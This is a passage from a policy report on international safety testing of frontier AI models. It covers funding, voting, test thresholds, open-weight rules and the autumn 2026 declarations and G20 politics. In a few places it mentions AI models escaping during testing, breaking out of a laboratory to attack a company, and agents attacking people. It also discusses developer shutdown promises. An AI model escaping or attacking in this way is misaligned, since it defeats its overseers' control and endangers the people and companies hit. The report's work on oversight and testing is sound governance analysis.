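A central body would be the most expensive design. If it needed as much money as UK AISI, roughly $80 million a year, and the Network's ten members split that equally, each would pay $8 million, almost as much as the United States spends on its own institute. Developers could pay instead, but a fee for each test would make the testers financially dependent on the companies they test. A fixed levy would be better because no company could withhold its share over a result it disliked. If frontier developers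 together had $100 billion in revenue, a levy of 0.08% would raise the $80 million.

Funding alone won't secure enough staff, because developers compete for the same specialists. National institutes could lend theirs, which would be cheaper than recruiting, but those staff shouldn't rule on models from the country they will soon return to work for. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body's staff serve limited terms, with quotas to ensure that every region is represented. Quotas would make the body acceptable to more countries, but they would be hard to fill in fields such as virology testing, where few countries have experienced people, so the body would have to train some of its own.

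Voting rules decide who can block a standard. Trager and colleagues list weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to keep the support of powerful countries. Consensus would give every member a veto. If votes were instead weighted by the size of each economy and a new standard needed a two-thirds majority, the United States, with roughly a quarter of the world economy, and China, with about a sixth, could block a standard together but not alone. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries currently most advanced in nuclear technology. For AI, the same rule would let the board change as countries caught up or fell behind, although countries that only use the technology would need separate seats.

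Members should vote on thresholds and methods, but never on whether a particular model passed. If a board could vote on the result for a model such as Heron 2, each government would have a reason to protect its own companies or slow down foreign ones. With a threshold agreed in advance, the testers would only have to measure the model against it.

### Keeping the tests up to date

A test can become useless as soon as models can pass it easily or have learned its answers. If that happened after six months and members agreed on a new test only every two years, the official test would be out of date three-quarters of the time. International rules often take far longer to update. The harmonised guideline on running drug trials dates from 1996. Regulators amended it in 2016 and completed a full revision in 2025.

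Thresholds also become outdated. In 2023 Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ training operations as an example of a level above which a model might need a licence. That is a tenth of the EU's present threshold, which may itself soon be too low.

The main agreement could contain only the lasting duties, such as notifying others of a new model and giving testers access. Tasks, token budgets and thresholds could go in an annex that a technical committee can change. Changes to the annex could take effect on a set date unless enough countries object, as many amendments to international shipping safety rules do, so that a slow or indifferent government doesn't hold up the rest. The period for objections could be 30 days.

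The committee would also need to keep some tasks secret and replace them often. Trager and colleagues point out that setting a good standard may require knowledge of the latest training methods, which leading countries won't want to share. They suggest that a country could sometimes recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it. Other members would find such a standard less persuasive and could reasonably adopt it only for a trial period.

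### Open-weight models

All four designs work best when a company keeps its model on its own servers. An open-weight model needs a verdict before release, because neither withdrawing a country's certificate nor banning imports would stop people from downloading it afterward.

Open-weight models are easier to test because nobody needs the developer's permission once the weights are public. A laboratory in Nairobi could run the same tests as one in London if it had the computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. This is a fair argument for models with modest abilities, because open weights let more people check and improve them. It is much less persuasive for a model that can carry out a serious attack by itself, since misuse would begin at the same time as public scrutiny.

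Rules would also have to cover altered versions of models. Thousands of people may retrain a popular open-weight model, and no institute could test every variant. Testers could instead fine-tune the original to estimate what a skilled user could get it to do. The developer of a later variant would need to notify them only if it had used a great deal of extra computing power or had clearly raised the model's abilities.

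No design can make a developer in a country outside the system wait for testing before it releases a model. The members could still agree to test the model within days of its release and publish one joint warning, so that banks and hospitals don't receive a different one from each country.

### Countries without testers

Most countries can't do safety testing alone. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they examined had better-prepared institutions than technical evaluation or compliance checking. They recommend making test tools, standard methods and public case studies available to more countries.

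Trager and colleagues go further and suggest that an international organisation could monitor companies for any government that asked. The organisation would do the technical work, and the home country would keep the power to punish violations. A small country would save the cost of building its own agency, and outsiders might find the results more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared nuclear inspections to lift inspections. A sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift would be less reassuring than one from an outside company.

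This service would help a country that has AI companies to supervise, but the models Kenyans use come from abroad. Kenya needs the right to see test results and to ask for tests that matter locally. Kenyan testers could also contribute checks that richer institutes lack, such as whether a model that refuses to help with mobile-payment fraud in English also refuses in Swahili. Other members could use the results.

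The chemical weapons organisation helps countries build their own skills. Laboratories usually begin with an easier competency test, and a twinning programme pairs them with other laboratories and exchanges staff for practical training. An AI scheme could do the same, with a first grade that allowed a laboratory to run standard tests and a higher grade that allowed it to test for dangerous abilities.

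### Combining the designs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that several researchers want to combine features of different institutions, and this makes sense for testing. Members of the Network could begin with compulsory notice and regular proficiency tests, and then recognise measurements from laboratories that passed. A small central office could choose the laboratories, hold the secret test tasks and settle disputes. It would need perhaps a few dozen people, far fewer than a full inspectorate. Audits of national regulators could follow once there was a common standard to audit them against.

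Under this arrangement, the company would give notice of Heron 2 in the first week, and the office would draw two laboratories from different countries. They would test the model over the next four weeks and send their results to the office and every member's regulator, with one laboratory reporting three successful attacks and the other six. In the sixth week, the office would have each laboratory run the attack 100 more times with the same token budget.

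Suppose Heron 2 succeeds in 90 of these 200 attempts, or 45%. The 95% range runs from about 38% to 52%, so the true rate could still be above the threshold of one half. With the same success rate, it would take about 400 attempts to bring the whole range below the threshold. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that is 40 billion tokens, and the company's launch would be approaching while the tests ran.

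The agreement would therefore have to say in advance how to treat a model whose measured range includes the threshold. For a serious attack, the safer rule is to count a model as over the threshold unless the whole range is below it. The office would publish the measurement in the seventh week, and under the agreement Heron 2 would need stronger safeguards. The American regulator would then have a week to require them. If it refused, the other governments would have the same measurement and could set their own conditions for letting Heron 2 into their markets.

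## Which governments and companies would take part?

Those conditions would matter to an American company only if enough governments set the same ones. Governments and companies signed several texts on AI in the autumn of 2026, and the texts with the fewest obligations attracted the broadest support. Neither the United States nor China has signed either of the two declarations that call for testing frontier models.

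### The September Call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met on AI. Its 22 signatories are Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. News reports gave the number of countries as 21, perhaps because Finland was counted twice or because another country had joined by the next day. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

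Besides testing and shared incident reports, the signatories want UN member states to explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This proposal is the closest to the central body described in the previous section, although exploring the idea would not commit anyone to founding the institution.

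The Call is a political statement with no legal force. Its signatories demand mandatory testing from companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories don't promise to pass the necessary laws. The EU's AI Act already applies in Germany and Spain, but signing the Call doesn't oblige Kenya to require anything.

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also reported that France had not signed. Other leaders could still sign later, but the Finnish list dates from the first day, so it doesn't show whether any did. France later hosted a declaration that cites the Call with approval, so readers could easily mistake France for a signatory.

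### The Paris Declaration

That declaration followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), a news report published the next day, instead lists six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone or the UK, and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI.

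Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States was not on the list.

The signatories promise more than those of the Call. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and name the Network as a body that could help make results comparable. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that "could encompass" testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

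Developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This improves on the EU's AI Act, which may not cover a model that escapes during testing.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives testers little access today could therefore comply without giving them more. Anthropic and the British government both signed, for example, but the declaration doesn't require Anthropic to give UK AISI the kind of early access it withheld for Mythos 5.1.

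Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so this promise requires nothing where no such standards exist. The declaration sets no deadlines, budget or penalties, and signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for reporting incidents would help. The French safety group CeSIA told reporters that the text lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

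Those criticisms are fair, but outsiders can easily check the repository to see whether the signatories are serious. If it is still empty in a year, or holds only test scores without token budgets and the number of attempts, the promise will have achieved little.

A narrower French declaration, on protecting children from AI, attracted far more support in the same week. Dozens of countries signed it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The UAE signed both it and the September Call, but isn't listed as a signatory of the Paris Declaration. Child protection is popular with voters, and it doesn't require any government to open its most advanced laboratories to foreigners.

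### The G20 statement

The United States and China both accepted an international text on AI on 2 September, when ministers of the G20, a group of the largest economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. However, its main message is that each country should make its own rules. The *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (UK government, 2026) calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions.

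They attached policy principles proposed by the United States. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the principles as non-binding and as a call to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The official text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), is milder. It calls for governments to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and limit new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law can't adequately address. It also supports international standards and voluntary cooperation.

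This leaves some room for shared testing. No existing sector regulator is responsible for a model that breaks out of a laboratory and attacks another company, so a government could reasonably call that a novel consideration. The ministers also encouraged members to advance the science of measuring AI and hoped that AI could reduce duplicate testing in trade. But the statement doesn't mention frontier models, dangerous abilities or incident reports. The ministers expected consumers to decide through market competition which models best meet their needs, and consumers can't tell whether a model would help someone attack a hospital.

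US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). If so, Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye supported national sovereignty on 2 September and called for an international institution 19 days later. Countries can use their sovereignty to create an institution, so the two positions are compatible in principle, but they suggest that the same governments will sign quite different texts depending on who is hosting.

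The table compares the Network's ten members with China and India. For the Call, it uses the list of 21 September.

| | In the Network | Signed the Call | Signed the Paris Declaration | In the G20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Canada** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **European Union** | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | No | Yes |
| **France** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
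| **Japan** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Kenya** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Singapore** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **South Korea** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **United Kingdom** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **United States** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **China** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **India** | No | No | No | Yes |

Eight of the Network's ten members have signed at least one of the two declarations, and South Korea and the United States have signed neither. The Network is therefore a natural place to carry out what both declarations call for. South Korea's decision not to sign is probably not a sign that it opposes testing, since it already has a frontier AI law and has run joint tests with Singapore.

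### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring the two groups together when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

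Burnham moved towards this position over the autumn. In September he said that warnings from people who know the technology had made him think again, though he didn't want to be a "doom-monger". *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports his view that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI. By December he was warning that AI could outpace human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

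*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations with the EU, the United States and China, and with its own expertise in UK AISI. Britain does have the expertise, but China may be less sure about its neutrality, because Britain belongs to an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, and UK AISI worked with its American counterpart, not a Chinese one, when it assessed a Chinese model.

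The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block the compact or insist on weaker wording. Britain could get all 20 members to support a general sentence about human control, or fewer to support specific duties, such as reporting incidents within five days. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, describes a plan for a "coalition of the willing" and says internal disagreements and tight deadlines make consensus very difficult.

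Britain could do both by having all members endorse a short text and letting those that want to go further add an annex with common tests and deadlines. But ministers might celebrate the short text and forget the annex.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Waiting avoids writing rules that soon clash with those of other countries, but it gives other governments some control over British law, since any delay to the compact would also hold up the legislation. A short law giving UK AISI a right of access to models sold in Britain wouldn't need to wait for an agreement, and it would show other countries that Britain was willing to accept the duties it was proposing.

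### The Dumfries House Principles

Companies also have their own text. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and ten principles followed on 4 December after confidential discussions. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) summarises them: AI should serve people and the environment, developers should show prudence at the frontier, people should remain accountable, and societies should share the benefits and burdens fairly. The foundation, which organised the discussions, says the aim isn't to prescribe a regulatory system.

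It isn't clear that any company has formally signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But the Ditchley Foundation names Google DeepMind, Amazon and others only as participants who contributed. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, likewise describes the principles as drawn up with companies.

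Google, Amazon and Nvidia were willing to take part here, whether or not they signed, but are missing from the Paris list. The principles commit them to little, because nobody can test whether a company has shown "prudence". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers now had to put them into practice, including by testing, verifying and monitoring systems as they change.

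### Washington and Beijing

The American government tests models through CAISSI, belongs to the Network and has ordered a classified test of hacking ability. But it wants companies to take part voluntarily and foreign governments to have no role in the rules. The United States did not take part in the Network's second and third joint exercises. President Trump has rejected international schemes to govern AI and called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", though Burnham says that Trump acknowledges some of the risks.

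Officials defend this position by arguing that new technologies usually resemble old ones. Michael Kratsios of the White House said in Chapel Hill that policymakers shouldn't treat each one as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than theoretical harm. That rule works badly for an open-weight model that can carry out serious attacks, because nobody can recall the model, though it is sensible for a faulty product that a company can recall after the first complaint.

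China's official position is closer to the September Call than its absence suggests. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported tests based on levels of risk and UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It also objected to exclusive groups and, in a clear reference to American export controls, to measures that disrupt the supply of technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai.

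So China may accept an international institution, but not one that Western governments designed without it. Other countries also have reason to be cautious, because an organisation in Shanghai might focus on access to technology and say little about whether Chinese models are dangerous. China's domestic tests focus on the content of chatbots' answers, and its government hasn't offered foreign testers access to unreleased Chinese models in any of this autumn's texts.

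China's support for the G20 statement, which leaves AI policy to each country, was probably deliberate, because China was willing to object to other texts. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only parts of a separate finance statement, objecting to language on trade imbalances and debt.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November the two countries' presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step included a shared test or a way for either government to check the other's models. Informal meetings have sometimes helped prepare for official ones. Before the Bletchley summit, for instance, the Ditchley Foundation and Berkeley brought Chinese participants together with leading AI researchers.

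American and British testers examined Kimi K3 without needing Moonshot's cooperation, and Chinese scientists can do the same with an American open-weight model. In a first exchange, each country's testers could run the same public tasks on one Chinese and one American open-weight model, then swap their full records. Neither side would reveal a secret model or its best elicitation methods, and each would learn whether the other's measurements were reliable.

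### Market access

Companies have a reason to accept foreign testing if they would otherwise lose customers. Suppose a company makes $200 million a year in profit in each of ten countries, and that passing a country's tests costs $400 million, including the sales it loses while it waits. If only one country requires the tests, the company does better to leave that country. If all ten accept the same tests, it pays $400 million to keep $2 billion. But if each country requires its own tests, the total cost is $4 billion and the company leaves all ten.

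Small countries gain bargaining power by agreeing on a common test, but lose it if each adds its own. A large developer might also prefer one common test to many separate ones, and so support an international system that its home government dislikes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed the Paris Declaration, although the US government has not.

The calculation works poorly for a Chinese developer that releases its model weights for free, because such a developer may earn little abroad. It also leaves out the harm to the countries themselves. If a country's businesses depend on a company's model, the government may give in before the company does.

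### Fear of losing a lead

Governments worry more about losing power than about losing sales. Chatham House describes the United States and China as racing for a strategic advantage that no rival could match, which makes losing look like a threat to a country's existence. Opponents of a slowdown often argue on these grounds.

The argument is stronger against tests that halt development than against tests that only delay release. Suppose American developers are 26 weeks ahead of Chinese ones, and only the Americans have to spend four weeks on tests before each release. If they can keep developing their next model during the tests, each model comes out four weeks late, and their lead in released models falls to 22 weeks and stays there. If they have to stop all development during the tests, they lose another four weeks with every generation, and after six generations their lead is down to two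 weeks.

A testing system that doesn't stop development should therefore be much easier for the leader to accept. It would also protect less, because a dangerous model could already be helping to build its successor while the tests ran. A longer wait would probably need both countries to take part, so that neither fell behind. As in the two-country game, each would still need a reason to believe that the other was waiting.

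### Distrust of foreign testers

A government may also fear that foreign testers will steal secrets or use their results against its companies. China and the United States both have grounds for this fear. A Chinese official could see an American report on a Chinese model as a competitor's marketing, particularly if American officials had edited it, and an American official could suspect a Chinese tester of trying to learn American companies' training methods.

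Companies that warn about AI's dangers may have a stake in how governments respond. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, says that Anthropic's warning about AI should be taken seriously, but not used as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. If the companies that warn about danger also call for tougher controls on Chinese competitors, Chinese officials will find it harder to believe the warnings, even when the warnings are right.

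Governments can reduce the problem by letting a third country do the sensitive work. Singapore, for example, has led joint exercises and works with both powers. But a neutral tester would still need access to the model and would have to convince each side that it wasn't passing information to the other.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In principle, it could offer to relax the controls if China accepted outside testing. But if Chinese leaders expect the controls to stay whatever they do, the offer gives them no reason to open their laboratories, and they have good reason to spend more on making their own chips.

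The exchange would also be risky for the American government, because chips are hard to take back once they reach China, while China could withdraw testers' access at any time. A gradual exchange, such as a fixed number of chips for each year of inspections, would be safer but still difficult for either government to accept. It would be unwise to delay joint testing until such a deal is reached.

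Reliance on American chips also affects other countries' choices. The UAE signed the Call but is building large data centres that use American chips, and a government in that position will hesitate to support a system that the US actively opposes.

### Open-weight developers

The Paris Declaration had to satisfy open-weight developers such as Mistral as well as companies that keep their models on their own servers, so its wording is firmer on some points than on others. Developers "commit" to disclosing known risks, but only "acknowledge" the danger that someone will remove a model's safeguards, along with the importance of preserving the benefits of open weights.

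The shutdown promise also means less for an open-weight model, because it covers only operations the developer controls, and the developer controls almost none of them once people have downloaded the weights. Open-weight developers can reasonably complain that a testing system designed for the largest companies could make it too expensive for small ones to publish useful and fairly harmless models.

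Testing could still help these developers. A bank that wants to run a model on its own computers may prefer one that a respected institute has examined. But this incentive fails for the models that most need testing, because a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to request a test. A developer that waits for a test will also lose users to rivals that publish first. Rules that exempt models well below the frontier and require early testing of the rest would address both problems better than a voluntary label.

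### A coalition without the two leaders

For now, willing governments would have to begin without the United States or China. Chatham House sees growing interest in doing so among middle powers, which have some influence but no leading AI industry. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that the UK should help these countries cooperate.

Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that Britain planned to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and that other governments had shown interest in UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos. In November, Britain agreed to cooperate with Norway on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

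The potential market is large. The 24 countries that have signed the Call, the Paris Declaration or both produce roughly a quarter of the world's economic output. With the rest of the EU, they produce nearly a third, more than the United States does. The EU already has enforceable rules, and its partners could ask companies for the same model reports that the AI Office receives, at little extra cost to the companies.

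Governments could use their own purchases too, by agreeing to buy AI services only from developers that give a member's institute early access to new models. That wouldn't need a treaty, and in most countries it would be quicker than a new law. Members could also start with the incident reports, by promising to warn one another within days when an AI agent attacks someone in another member country.

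Countries could avoid acting alone by agreeing that the stricter duties apply only once enough others have joined. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. A testing agreement could similarly delay its stricter duties until its members made up a quarter of the AI market, so that no country had to risk losing access to the best models by going first.

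The coalition's weakness is that most leading models come from the United States or China. It could test only the models that developers release or agree to show it. The American government could cut off a British or French tester's access even to those with another order like the one it gave Anthropic in June 2026.

The members have some leverage over hardware because the Netherlands, which signed both declarations, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. But the Dutch government seems very unlikely to withhold these machines to force the United States to accept testing. That would be a drastic step against an ally, and the machines contain American parts, which gives Washington leverage too.

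Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the United States and China to join. He is right about that aim, because a coalition without access to the most capable internal models can't prevent a company from losing control of one. Without the two countries, the coalition could still achieve more modest aims, such as comparable test results, faster warnings and better terms for countries that use AI but don't build it.

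It could also prepare for the leading powers to change their minds. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination and what governments should do beforehand. Waiting for a crisis would be a poor strategy, because the hacking incidents of summer 2026 helped to produce the September Call but didn't persuade either leading power to sign it, and a crisis serious enough to do so might cause terrible harm. If one comes anyway, governments will want an agreed incident form, a list of people to phone in each capital and a set of tests that several laboratories have already tried, and they won't have time to develop these during the crisis.
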